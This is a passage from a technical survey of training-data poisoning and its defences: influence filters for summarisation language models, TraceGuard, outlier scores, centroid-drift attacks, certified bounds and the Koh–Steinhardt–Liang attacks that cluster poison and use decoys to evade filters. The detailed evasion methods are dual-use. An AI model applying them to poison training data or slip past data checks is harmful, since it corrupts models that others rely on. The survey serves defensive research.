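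*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) uses influence to protect language models that summarise documents. The attacker pairs ordinary documents with altered summaries, such as ones that make a positive article sound negative or change a key fact. The defender trains the model on all the data, calculates each training example's average influence on 1,000 clean documents, and marks the most influential 20 percent as suspect. Other programs then check those examples for reversed sentiment, toxic language, factual errors and social bias. With 10 percent of the data poisoned, the method found 90.4 percent of the poisoned examples, and 89.2 percent of the examples it flagged were poisoned.

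Thota and Nilizadeh then spread the poison evenly across high, medium and low levels of influence. Recall, the share of poison found, fell from 90.4 to 73.8 percent. Even the lower figure may be too high, because the recall figures may count only the poison that reached the further checks. In their main experiment, the most influential 20 percent of examples contained between 71 and 86 percent of the poison, depending on the model and the attack. The further checks only clear suspects, so they cannot raise recall, yet recall after them was between 84 and 94 percent.

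Unlike RONI, this filter needs no clean starting model, but it still needs clean documents that resemble the ones the attacker cares about. For defenders who have none, Thota and Nilizadeh suggest using training examples with low influence instead. An attacker who spreads poison across influence levels would get some of it into that supposedly clean set.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, use neither the clean set nor the target. They reason that a small amount of poison can change a model only if many poisoned examples push it the same way, and that this coordination should leave traces in the data. Their filter, made for collections of captioned images, looks for phrases that recur across dissimilar images and for images whose captions differ from those of similar images. It ranks the examples by six such measures and removes a group that stands out in several rankings, without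 training the model it is meant to protect.

In tests against 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed on average 98.4 percent of the poison and 5.4 percent of the clean examples. The poison it missed could still be enough for an attack to succeed. TraceGuard removed 91 percent of the poison from an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack's success rate went from 93.1 to 94.0 percent. In a separate run, removing only the poison that TraceGuard had detected left the success rate at 79 percent, while removing all the poison brought it down to 1.6 percent.

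Li, Xiao and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the filter worked. One attacker alternated between two wordings of the target phrase, so that neither recurred as often. TraceGuard then found only 13 percent of the poison, and the attack succeeded 16 percent of the time instead of 1.6 percent. In another case, the changes that hid the poison also cut the attack's success rate without any defence from 87 to 8 percent. TraceGuard missed the poison at all four poisoning rates they tried below 5 percent, and it removed between 5 and 20 percent of collections that contained no poison.

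## Removing outliers before training

Outlier removal scores each training example by its distance from the rest of the data, so it needs neither time slices nor held-out mail. Researchers were already using it around 2000, mostly to remove accidental errors and stray attacks.

### Early filters for attacks and labelling errors

Eskin (2000), in *Anomaly Detection over Noisy Data Using Learned Probability Distributions*, worked with records of system calls, the requests that a running program makes to its operating system. Some of the records might contain attacks, so Eskin treated the data D as a mixture of two sources:

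D = (1 − λ) · M + λ · A

M is the distribution of normal data, A is the distribution of anomalies, and λ is the share of anomalies, which the method assumes to be small. The program estimates M from the data. It usually takes A to be uniform, meaning that an anomaly could equally well be anything. All examples start in the normal set. For each example x, the program calculates how much better the mixture would explain the data if x were an anomaly. Ignoring the slight change in M when x leaves, this is

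gain = ln[λ · P_A(x)] − ln[(1 − λ) · P_M(x)]

where P_A(x) and P_M(x) are the probabilities of x under the two distributions. If the gain exceeds a cut-off, the program moves x to the anomalous set and estimates M again from what remains.

A companion paper, *Detecting Errors within a Corpus using Anomaly Detection*, applied the method to 1.25 million words of newspaper text that people had tagged by part of speech. One tag marked the word "the" as a noun, and the model gave that tag a likelihood of 0.000035. If 1 percent of tags are wrong and a wrong tag is equally likely to be any of 50, the probability of an error producing this tag is 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.0002. An error is therefore nearly six times as likely as a correct tag.

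The program flagged 7,055 tags, and judges checked a sample of 400 from the 4,000 most suspicious. Among the cases they were sure about, 69 percent of those from the top thousand and 44 percent overall were real errors. Deleting all 4,000 would have removed more good tags than bad ones, though the loss would have been trivial in a collection of that size. The judges did not check unflagged tags, so the study doesn't measure how many errors the program missed. Eskin expected it to miss inconsistencies between the people doing the tagging, because these affect a large part of the text and so look normal. A poisoner can also make a pattern look normal by repeating it often enough.

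Leonid Portnoy, also at Columbia, grouped network connections by similarity in an undergraduate thesis, *Intrusion detection with unlabeled data using clustering* (2000), and in a 2001 paper with Eskin and Salvatore Stolfo. Their program puts each connection into the nearest existing cluster, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough. It then labels the large clusters normal and the small ones attacks. The method works only if normal connections far outnumber attacks and the sample resembles the network's everyday traffic. On data from the Lincoln Laboratory simulation, it detected 40 to 55 percent of attacks, with a false positive rate of 1.3 to 2.3 percent.

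A flood meant to use up a network's bandwidth can contain about as many connections as the normal traffic (*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Network Intrusion Detection*, Leung and Leckie, 2005). It would then form a large cluster of its own.

Brodley and Friedl (1999), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, wanted to remove wrong labels. They were making maps of vegetation from satellite data, and the three existing maps from which they took their labels agreed on only about 20 percent of the Earth's land surface. Their filter works as follows:

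1. Divide the training set into four parts.
2. Train three different kinds of classifier on three of the parts, and have them classify the examples in the fourth.
3. Repeat until the classifiers have tested every part.
4. Remove an example if enough of the classifiers disagree with its label. A majority filter requires two of the three, and a consensus filter requires all three.
5. Train the final classifier on the remaining examples.

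To test it, they swapped labels at random between classes that people easily confuse, such as "bare ground" and "shrubs and bare ground". The table shows the results for a classifier that gives each new example the label of its nearest neighbour. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for the majority filter and the second for the consensus filter. Without swapped labels or filtering, the classifier's accuracy was 87.3 percent.

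| Labels swapped | Accuracy, no filter | Accuracy, filtered | Good examples removed | Bad examples kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 84.2% | 87.3%, 87.4% | 16%, 6% | 5%, 14% |
| 14.2% | 76.5% | 85.0%, 82.8% | 20%, 7% | 18%, 42% |
| 21.7% | 71.9% | 80.2%, 77.8% | 26%, 8% | 28%, 55% |
| 29.4% | 67.3% | 75.0%, 72.9% | 29%, 10% | 37%, 66% |

The majority filter usually gave better accuracy even though it threw away two to three times as many good examples. Brodley and Friedl conclude that keeping bad data does more harm than losing good data when data is plentiful, and they recommend the consensus filter when it is scarce. Some of the "good" examples may also have been mislabeled, since nobody knew which original labels were right.

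If each classifier misclassified a fifth of the examples, independently of the others, a consensus filter would remove less than 1 percent of the good examples. The measured rate was 6 to 10 percent, which suggests that the classifiers often misclassified the same examples.

The three classifiers voted more accurately on new examples after the training data was filtered. With 14.2 percent of labels swapped, their vote was 85.4 percent accurate after consensus filtering and 80.1 percent accurate without filtering. On a smaller set of credit card applications, filtering stopped helping once the experimenters swapped labels at a rate of 30 percent or more. The filter is trained on the same mislabeled data, and at those rates there were probably too few correct labels to build an accurate filter.

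Random label errors conflict with one another, but a poisoner can make all the poisoned examples consistent. If a program splits the training set into four random parts and checks each part with a classifier trained on the other three, each classifier has already learned from about three quarters of the poison.

### Five outlier scores

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes five scores that cover many of the filters in use. Each filter estimates what is normal from the whole training set, including any poison. It then sets a cut-off for each class, such as spam or ham, that discards a chosen share of the examples. A filter's feasible set is all the examples it would let through.

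In the formulas below, x is an example's list of features, such as its word counts, and y is its label. μ_y is the centre of class y, which is the average of the examples with that label, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector.

The L2 score is the distance to the class centre:

L2 = ‖x − μ_y‖

Outlier removal catches examples that are extreme in any direction, such as an email containing an entire dictionary. But it gives every feature equal weight, so ordinary variation in thousands of unimportant words can hide a shift in the few that matter.

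The slab score counts only displacement along the line between the two class centres, μ₊ and μ₋:

slab = |(μ₊ − μ₋) · (x − μ_y)|

Suppose ham is centred at (0, 0) and spam at (4, 0), and ordinary spam varies by up to 6 units vertically but only 1 horizontally. An example at (0, 0) labelled "spam" has an L2 score of 4, which is normal for spam. Its slab score is 16, while ordinary spam scores at most 4, so the slab filter removes it. The L2 filter would remove an example at (4, 10), but the slab filter would keep it because its slab score is 0.

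For the loss score, the defender trains a model θ on all the data and measures how badly it fits each example:

loss score = ℓ(θ; x, y)

This method catches examples whose labels don't fit the pattern in the rest of the data. For a linear model, it resembles the slab score, except that the direction is learned during training.

The SVD score takes its name from singular value decomposition, a method of finding the few directions that account for most of the data. If V holds those main directions, the score is the length of the part of x that they can't account for:

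SVD score = ‖x − VVᵀx‖

Koh and colleagues use the smallest number of directions that leaves less than 5 percent of the data's total squared length unexplained. The score detects unusual combinations of features. In ordinary mail, words such as "invoice" and "payment" tend to occur together. A message of unrelated words breaks many such patterns even if none of its word counts is high.

The k-NN score is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, with k set to 5 in their experiments. It catches isolated examples wherever they lie. If a class consists of two tight groups, at −10 and +10, a lone example at 0 is at the class centre. Its L2 score is 0, the lowest possible, but its k-NN score is about 10. *Methods of unsupervised anomaly detection using a geometric framework* (Arnold, Eskin and colleagues, 2016), a patent from the Columbia group, describes a similar method that flags points in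 sparse regions.

### Outliers that hide one another

Several outliers together can shift the statistics so much that none of them stands out, which statisticians call masking. Grubbs' test, which Tan, Steinbach and Kumar (2004) describe in their lecture slides *Anomaly detection*, illustrates the problem. The test takes the value furthest from the mean and divides its deviation by the standard deviation, which the outliers themselves increase. If the result exceeds a cut-off, usually about 2.3 for ten values, the tester removes that value and repeats the test on the rest.

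In a sample of nine values of 0 and one of 100, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 31.6, so the outlier scores 90 / 31.6, or 2.85, and the test removes it. With eight values of 0 and two of 100, the mean rises to 20 and the standard deviation to 42.2. Each outlier now scores only 1.90, so the test stops without removing either. Moving both outliers to a million would leave their scores at 1.90, because the mean and standard deviation would grow in proportion.

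Three of the five outlier scores are easy to mask with a small group of points:

- Six identical examples have k-NN scores of 0 when k is 5, because each has five neighbours at no distance at all.
- A model fits a cluster of poisoned examples more closely than a single one, because learning one means learning them all. This lowers their loss scores.
- The SVD filter may adopt the direction of the poison as one of its main directions. Suppose 1,000 clean examples lie along a single line at distance 1 from the origin, and one poisoned example lies at distance 5 in a perpendicular direction. It accounts for 25 of the total squared length of 1,025, or 2.4 percent. The filter ignores that direction and gives the example a score of 5. Three such examples account for 7 percent, so the filter has to include their direction, and their scores fall to 0.

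The L2 score is harder to mask because if 3 percent of a class is poison at one distant point, the class centre moves only 3 percent of the way towards it. Koh and colleagues used both clustering and careful placement to build attacks that pass all five filters.

One way to limit masking is to estimate what is normal with a statistic that a few bad values can't distort, such as the median. The median of eight 0s and two 100s is 0, so both outliers remain obvious. The survey *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola and colleagues, 2009) calls this noise accommodation and distinguishes it from noise removal, in which a program deletes unwanted data before analysing the rest. A filter can do both by measuring each value's distance from the median and removing values that are too far from it. The median fails once more than half the values are bad.

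### Losing rare but legitimate examples

A filter that always discards the most unusual 5 percent of a class will discard legitimate data when there is no poison. If 8 percent of the class is poison, the filter will leave at least three eighths of the poison in place. The legitimate examples it discards will probably be disproportionately of rare kinds, since these are by definition far from the rest.

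Brodley and Friedl found an extreme case in records of bush fires in Australia. Each record described one day's weather and had a label from 1 (no fire) to 8 (the most severe). Before filtering, 972 of the 3,453 days in the training set had fires. After majority filtering, with no labels swapped, about 2,145 days remained, and an average of 49 of them had fires. The filter removed almost all of the 16 days in the two most severe classes.

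Filtering nevertheless improved accuracy on the test data. About 70 percent of all days had no fire, so a classifier trained on the filtered data could do well by predicting "no fire" nearly every time. Overall accuracy alone would not have revealed that the filtered data contained almost no fires. Brodley and Friedl suspect that the weather records couldn't separate the degrees of severity, or that the labels were too subjective for any filter to be accurate.

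Setting a separate cut-off for each class, as Koh and colleagues do, would prevent a whole class from being removed, but it doesn't protect small groups within a class, such as mail in a language that few of an organisation's staff use. Brodley and Friedl mention an earlier method in which an expert decides whether untypical examples are errors or exceptions, but this is practical only for small training sets.

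### Dragging the centre of a self-filtering detector

Some detectors filter their data as it arrives, by learning only from points that they already classify as normal. An attacker can't add an extreme point to such a detector's training set, but can add a long series of barely acceptable ones. Each one slightly shifts the boundary of what the detector accepts, so the next point can be a little more extreme.

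Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph analysed this attack in 2006. Kloft and Laskov (2010) proved the 2006 result in another way and extended it in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. The detector stores the average c of its n training points and accepts a new point if it lies within a fixed radius r of c. Payl is a more elaborate detector of the same general kind. The attacker knows c and wants the detector to accept an exploit that lies outside the radius. Kloft and Laskov consider it realistic that the attacker knows c, because an attacker can often observe much the same traffic as the detector.

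The attacker does best to put each poison point on the boundary, in the direction of the exploit. If the detector keeps all its data, the first poison point is one of n + 1 points in the average, so it moves the centre by r/(n + 1). The next moves it by r/(n + 2), and so on. After i poison points, the distance D that the centre has moved, measured in radii, is

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

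Solving for i gives the number of points the attacker needs:

i ≥ n · (e^D − 1)

The cost grows exponentially with distance because every accepted point makes the next one count for less.

A detector that keeps everything also adapts more and more slowly to real changes on the network, so many detectors replace an old point each time they learn a new one. In the simplest version, the detector removes a point's worth of weight from the current average, which leaves the centre where it is, and then adds the new point with weight 1/n. Each poison point now moves the centre by r/n, however many came before it, so

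D = i/n

For a detector that starts with 1,000 points, the attacker needs roughly these numbers of poison points:

| Distance to move the centre | All data kept | Each new point replaces an old one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 radii | 220 | 200 |
| 1 radius | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,000 | 5,000 |

Moving the centre by three radii gets an exploit accepted that was originally up to four radii away.

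Choosing which old point to remove doesn't solve the problem. Removing one at random gives the same result on average. Removing the oldest is somewhat worse for the defender, because the early points lie behind the moving centre and removing them pushes it further forward. Under this rule, if all the incoming points are poison, the attacker needs only about 700 points to move the centre by one radius. Kloft and Laskov also tried removing the point nearest to the new one, which should keep the training set varied. In simulations with 100 training points, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of poison points. With many features, it moved even faster than under the simplest rule.

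They then tested this last rule on real web requests and 20 kinds of exploit, starting with 250 training points. To get an exploit accepted, the attacker had to replace at most 35 percent of these points, or about 88 requests. The detector accepted at least one exploit without any poisoning. The exploits lay only slightly outside the normal radius, so keeping all the data would have made the attack only a little harder, as the top row of the table suggests. Keeping old data protects well only against exploits that look very different from normal traffic.

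These calculations assume that the attacker sends all the new data. On a busy server, harmless requests keep arriving and pull the centre back. Let ν be the attacker's share of the new points. On average, the poison pushes the centre forward by ν · r/n per arriving point, and the harmless points pull it back by (1 − ν) · D · r/n. The two balance when

D = ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker who sends 5 percent of the data can therefore move the centre by only about 0.05 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. The attacker would have to send half of all the traffic to move it by one radius, and three quarters to move it by three. Anagram has no such protection, since a single packet can stop it from detecting an attack. Payl keeps separate averages for each packet length, so the limit depends on the attacker's share of the packets that are the same length as the exploit.

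The balance breaks down if the centre moves so far that the detector starts rejecting harmless points, because rejected points no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov propose to stop learning and reload a saved model whenever the false positive rate exceeds a limit α. The bound on the average displacement then becomes

D ≤ [ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

With ν at 5 percent and α at 1 percent, this is about 0.06 radii. To enforce the limit, the site needs a way to tell false alarms from real ones.

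Discarding old data is much safer on a server where the attacker can supply only a small share of the traffic than on one with little other traffic. The owner of the quieter server could keep more data, but the detector would then take longer to learn legitimate changes. Suppose normal traffic shifts to a new centre, still within the accepted radius. A detector that started with 1,000 points and keeps everything needs 9,000 new points to move 90 percent of the way there, while one that replaces old points needs about 2,300. Doubling the number of points in the replacing detector doubles both the attacker's work and the time the detector takes to learn the new traffic.

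## Attacks built to pass outlier filters

Outlier filters work well against attackers who ignore them. Koh and colleagues tested their filters against several existing poisoning attacks, and the filters defeated all of them. But those attacks were not designed to evade filters, so the tests did not show how the filters would perform against an attacker who adapts to them. In 2018 the three researchers built three attacks to test this, starting from a calculation they had published a year earlier.

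Most of this work concerns linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an example, such as the count of each word in an email, by a weight. It adds up the results and classifies the example by whether the total, its score, is positive or negative. The main kind in these studies is the support vector machine (SVM), which learns its weights by minimising the hinge loss:

loss = max(0, 1 − y · score)

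Here y is +1 or −1, depending on the label. The loss is zero if the score is on the correct side of zero and at least 1 away from it. The loss is at least 1 for every misclassified example and has no upper limit.

### A limit on the damage

A defence that stops every known attack may still fail against the next one. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore calculated how much damage any attack could do if all its poison had to lie inside a fixed feasible set. The argument has four steps:

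1. With enough training data, a model's average loss on new examples is close to its average loss on the clean training examples.
2. Losses are never negative, so the loss on the clean examples is at most the loss on the clean and poisoned examples together.
3. Training finds the model with the lowest total loss, so that total is no higher than the total for any other model θ.
4. The poison raises the total for θ the most if all of it sits at the feasible point that θ fits worst.

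For any model θ, this gives an approximate limit:

test loss after poisoning ≤ average clean loss of θ + ε × (highest loss of θ at any feasible point)

ε is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. Suppose θ has an average loss of 0.03 on the clean data, and its highest loss anywhere in the feasible set is 0.2. With ε at 0.3, the limit is 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09. Since every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, the error rate can't exceed 9 percent. If the highest loss were 20, the limit would be 6.03, which guarantees nothing.

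Every choice of θ gives a valid limit, so the procedure searches for the lowest one. It finds the feasible point that the current model fits worst, adjusts the model to fit that point better, and repeats. The points it finds also form an attack, and comparing the damage from that attack with the limit shows how loose the limit is.

Steinhardt and colleagues gave the defender the unrealistic advantage of knowing the true centre of each class. The defender applied the L2 and slab filters together. This defence worked well on two sets of images, MNIST-1-7 (handwritten 1s and 7s) and Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish). With ε at 30 percent, the certified upper bound on error was 7 percent for the digits and 10 percent for the photographs, and none of the attacks they tried pushed the error above 4 percent. The defence did much worse on the IMDB collection of film reviews, which the classifier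 had to sort into positive and negative. Despite the defender's advantage, poison amounting to 3 percent of the clean data raised the error from 12 to 23 percent.

The certificates are approximate. They assume that removing outliers from the clean data hardly changes the model, and calculating them requires the clean data, which a defender under attack doesn't have. Steinhardt and colleagues present them as a way to assess a defence at the design stage.

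A real defender also has to estimate the class centres from data that includes the poison. With up to 5 percent poison, this made little difference, and both image sets remained safe. At 30 percent, an attack raised the error to 40 percent on the digits and 22 percent on the photographs. The attack moved a class centre, which turned the line along which the slab filter measures distance. The filter then accepted poison far on the wrong side of the other class.

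### Why the data set matters so much

The film reviews contain 89,527 different words, most of which have nothing to do with whether the reviewer liked the film. Genuine reviews vary so much in these words that an L2 filter has to accept reviews far from the class centre. An attacker can then add reviews that are just as far from the centre but differ in the words that shift the score.

Suppose the filter accepts anything within 10 units of the centre, and the classifier gives each of 100 words a weight of 0.05. Using one of those words ten more times moves a review 10 units and changes its score by 0.5. Using each of the 100 words once more also moves the review 10 units (the square root of 100), but changes its score by 5. Many weakly informative words therefore give the attacker much more influence for the same distance. The digits have only 784 features, and the two classes are far apart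 compared with the distances the filters allow.

In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) turned this explanation into two ratios. One divides the distance between the class centres by the typical spread within a class. The other divides the same distance by the width of the region where the attacker may place poison. They measured all three quantities along the direction of the clean classifier's weights, and used 3 percent poison to attack SVMs that had no filter.

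| Data | Error without poison | Increase, in percentage points | Separation / spread | Separation / region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Census records | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogs and fish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron email | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
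| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

A low error rate before the attack gave no protection. When Suya and colleagues removed the 3 percent of Enron emails nearest the boundary between spam and ham, a classifier trained on clean data became almost perfect, but poisoning it was as easy as before. The census records were hard to classify but also hard to poison. The table shows only a correlation across seven data sets, two of them nearly the same. But when Suya and colleagues gradually changed one factor for the digits 1 and 7, the vulnerability also changed gradually.

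### Why two distinct points are enough

The 2018 attacks put poisoned examples in tight clusters to hide them from the k-NN, SVD and loss filters. Koh and colleagues proved that clustering need not make the poison less effective. If some set of poisoned examples leads a two-class SVM to learn particular weights, the attacker can produce the same weights with no more examples, placed at only two distinct points, one in each class. The theorem also covers logistic regression, another linear classifier.

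The proof depends on how each example pulls on the SVM's weights during training. Training ends where the pulls of all the examples and a penalty on large weights cancel out. An example that the SVM classifies correctly by a wide enough margin does not pull. Any other example pulls in proportion to its feature list, in a direction that depends on its label. So poison labelled spam affects the trained weights only through the sum of its feature lists.

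Suppose three poisoned emails have counts of (2, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3) for two words. The sum is (6, 3). Three copies of their average, (2, 1), have the same sum and therefore the same effect. The average must also pass the filter, which it does if the feasible set is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. The L2, slab, loss and SVD filters all have convex feasible sets for each class. The k-NN filter doesn't, but identical copies pass it anyway. The same argument gives a second point for the poison labelled ham. Attacking a classifier with k classes takes up to k(k − 1) distinct points, or 90 for the ten digits.

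The theorem assumes the feasible set is fixed, but moving the poisoned points changes which points the filter accepts. Koh and colleagues argue that this change will usually help the attacker. They also say that if the defender deletes repeated examples, the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy to evade this.

Word counts in emails must be whole numbers, but the best poisoned point might contain 0.4 of a word. Koh and colleagues rounded at random, so that 0.4 became 1 in 40 percent of the copies and 0 in the rest. With thousands of words, this scattered the copies, so they made fewer rounded emails and used each one two or three times. Rounding also pushed the emails further from the class centre, because the square of 0.4 is 0.16 but the average square after rounding is 0.4. They therefore chose points whose expected distance after rounding would still pass the L2 filter.

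### Choosing the outcome first

Clustering does not get poison past the L2 and slab filters, which depend on the class centres. To pass them, the attacker has to search the feasible set for the most harmful points. This search is slow because the harm depends on the trained model, which changes every time the attacker moves the poison.

The influence attack is the most direct of the three. It uses influence functions to estimate which small change to each poisoned point would raise the test loss most, then makes those changes. It moves any point that has left the feasible set to the nearest point inside it, and repeats the process.

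The other two attacks start from decoy parameters, the weights of a bad classifier that the attacker wants the defender to learn. A good decoy misclassifies many test examples but still fits the clean training data fairly well. Otherwise, a few percent of poison could not make it the model with the lowest total loss. To find decoys, Koh and colleagues reversed the labels of the test examples that the clean classifier fitted worst, added copies of these examples to the clean data, and trained a classifier on the result. Because the original labels of these examples already fitted badly, a classifier can learn the reversed labels without fitting the clean data much worse. For Enron, they tried 48 decoys and kept the one that produced the most errors.

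In the KKT attack, the attacker looks for poison whose pull on the model cancels the pull of the clean data at the decoy, so training ends there. The name refers to the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which describe the best solution of a constrained problem. Averaging is a simple example with one parameter. Suppose 100 clean numbers average 0, and the attacker wants to raise the average to 0.3 by adding three more. The three must average 10.3, because 3 × 10.3 / 103 = 0.3. If the filter removes everything above 8, the attacker can't reach that decoy, and the highest possible average is 24 / 103, or 0.23. In the experiments, attacks that fell short of an ambitious decoy sometimes did more harm than attacks that reached a modest one.

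Decoys also help the attacker get past the loss filter. An example's loss depends on the trained model, which does not exist until the poison is in place, so the attacker can't check the loss directly. But if the attack works, the defender's model will be close to the decoy. The attacker therefore uses only poison with a low loss under the decoy, because it will probably also have a low loss under the defender's model and pass the filter.

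The 2017 procedure repeatedly chooses the feasible point that the current model fits worst. The final model often fits these points badly too, so the loss filter can remove them. The min-max attack uses the same procedure but prevents this by choosing only from feasible points that have a low loss under the decoy.

### Results on spam and film reviews

Koh and colleagues let the attacker add poison equal to 3 percent of the clean data, or about 124 emails for Enron and 750 reviews for IMDB. The defender removed the most unusual 5 percent of each class and trained an SVM on the rest. The researchers built each attack to pass all five filters and then tested it against each filter separately. The error rates below are for whichever filter protected the classifier best.

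| Attack | Enron error, test emails known | Enron error, test emails unknown | Time to reach 17% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 10.9% | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 16.5% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 19.0% | 28 minutes |

Without poisoned data, the error on Enron was 3 percent. On IMDB, poisoning raised the error from 12 to 29 percent. The influence attack was too slow to run on a collection as large as IMDB, and it was the slowest attack on Enron even though it was the only one that used a graphics processor.

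Removing 5 percent of each class was not always enough to remove all of the 3 percent poison, because the poison could be concentrated in one class. About 30 percent of the Enron training emails were spam, but the influence attack labelled about 70 percent of its 124 poisoned emails as spam, or about 87. The filter removed 5 percent of all emails labelled spam, or about 66, so even a perfect outlier score would have left about 20 poisoned emails. This can explain only a small part of the result, since 20 poisoned emails would do much less harm than 124.

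Both clustering and decoys were necessary. Koh and colleagues ran a basic version of the influence attack that optimised each poisoned email separately and used simple rounding. The poison spread out, so the loss and SVD filters removed much of it and kept the error at or below about 11 percent. Restoring only the clustering brought the attack to within a few percentage points of its full strength. Without decoys, the min-max attack reached only 10.0 percent error against the loss filter.

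The image sets were harder to poison, as the 2017 certificates predicted. The influence attack raised the error on Dogfish from 1 to 8 percent and hardly affected MNIST-1-7. An attack that could only add test emails with reversed labels also achieved little, raising the Enron error by about 2 percentage points even though the defender used only the L2 filter.

Suya and colleagues later objected that some of the poisoned examples in the 2017 and 2018 evaluations were invalid. In their own tests on Enron, poisoning still raised the error to 28.8 percent with the L2 and slab filters in place, compared with 34.8 percent with no filter. The filters are therefore vulnerable, and on this data they prevented only about a fifth of the damage.

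### What the attacker had to know

In the main experiments, the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure. Few real attackers would know all of this, but Koh and colleagues argue that a defence should not depend on secrecy, and that some attackers know the test data because they choose it. For example, someone who wants a classifier to accept every article from one website can collect those articles in advance.

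An attacker who does not know the test emails can aim for errors on the training emails instead. In experiments, this reduced the min-max attack's effect by about a quarter and the influence attack's by about half.

The attacker's knowledge of how the defender trained the model mattered more. Koh and colleagues tested one defender who trained the SVM with a single pass through the data and another who used logistic regression. All three attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter now prevented much of the damage, because the defender's model had slightly different weights that gave some of the poison a higher loss than the attacker had planned. A defender could therefore benefit from keeping the training method secret, but an attacker could respond by choosing poison with a lower loss.

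With the L2 filter, stronger regularisation (a heavier penalty on large weights) generally made the attacks more effective, even though it limits the effect of any single example. A heavily regularised model is less able to fit the poison and the clean data at once, so it makes more errors on clean data.

The experiments tested only attackers who had the clean training data. Koh and colleagues expect similar data to work nearly as well if the training set is large, because the attacks mainly use an average over that set. This substitution seems likely to work for film reviews, which are public, but less likely to work for an organisation's private mail.

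The attacker also chose the label of every poisoned example, which is a strong assumption for a spam filter. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a person might label some of the examples differently. In the dictionary attack, everything the attacker sent entered the training set as spam, but these attacks also need some poisoned emails to be labelled as ham. An attacker might get those labels on a service that learns from its users' reports, but it would be much harder in an office where staff check the labels.

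Finally, the classifiers were linear, and Koh and colleagues left open whether their attacks would work on neural networks. The 2017 limit and the two-point theorem both assume that training finds the single best set of weights, which is realistic for an SVM but not for a neural network. An attack on a neural network might succeed or fail depending on the random values its training starts from.

### Does stronger poison stand out more?

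A different objection is that poisoned examples have to be unusual to do much harm, so an attacker who hides them must also weaken them. Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested this on LASSO, a linear method that also selects which features to use. For each of their data sets, which covered spam, credit applications and voting records from the US Congress, they mixed two poisoned examples from an existing attack with 40 legitimate ones. Three of their four outlier detectors ranked the poisoned examples as the most unusual on every data set.

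They then gave the attacker a new objective:

damage − φ × outlier score

φ sets how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. In the version they tested, the attacker simply refused to place poison further than a chosen distance from the nearest legitimate example. With a short distance, the detectors usually ranked some legitimate examples as more unusual than the poison. As the distance grew, so did both the damage and the outlier score, for every combination of detector and data set.

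In a small artificial example, one poisoned point among 50 clean ones reduced accuracy from 96.1 to 87.8 percent without a filter. With a filter, an attacker who chose the most damaging distance could reduce it only to about 94 percent. The filter prevented about three quarters of the damage, compared with the fifth that the L2 and slab filters prevented on Enron.

The number of poisoned points probably accounts for part of the difference. Frederickson and colleagues used only one or two, which had to stay near legitimate examples to look normal, while the 124 poisoned emails in the Enron attacks could look normal by staying near one another. The artificial example also had only two features, so the attacker had few directions in which to hide a shift. The trade-off exists in both studies, but it gives much less protection when the attacker can coordinate many examples across thousands of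 features.

Most filters still examine examples one at a time. According to the 2026 paper *TraceGuard*, recent filters for captioned images use increasingly capable models but still judge each image-caption pair separately.

*Pick your Poison* (2023) studied a related trade-off in image classifiers. Its attacks plant a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an image contains a certain pattern. Once an attack succeeded almost every time, adding more poison did not make it much easier to detect, contrary to what the researchers expected. Their detectors searched the trained model for the pattern, so the result does not apply directly to filters that examine the data.

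### Better filters and stealthier attacks

Koh and colleagues expected that more sophisticated filters would stop their three attacks, and that attackers would then find ways past the new filters. They doubted that modeling normal data more accurately would stop such attacks for good. Even a filter based on the exact distribution of the clean data has to accept everything plausible under it, and an attacker can choose plausible examples that are all skewed in the same direction. For instance, if clean values follow a bell curve around 0 and a value of 1 is ordinary, an attacker who adds 1,000 values of 1 to 9,000 clean values moves the average to 0.1.

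They were more hopeful about changing how the model learns. The hinge loss has no upper limit, so a few badly fitted examples can outweigh many good ones. If training could directly minimise the number of errors, an attacker with a share ε of the data could add at most ε / (1 − ε) to the error rate on the training set. For a share of 3 percent, that is about 3.1 percentage points, compared with the 21 points that the min-max attack added on Enron. But minimising the number of errors is computationally very hard, and easier approximations might let the attacker steer training towards a bad solution.

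Koh and colleagues also saw promise in SEVER, a method that repeatedly trains a model and removes the examples with the most unusual gradients. SEVER is provably robust under certain assumptions about the data. They suggested testing it with attacks designed to defeat it.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, tested SEVER and two other defences on models that predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan. One of the others, TRIM, repeatedly retrains on whichever examples the model fits best. The third, the Huber method, reduces the weight of large errors. The attacker knew the model and the training data but not which defence was in use, and maximised

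α × damage − (1 − α) × risk of detection

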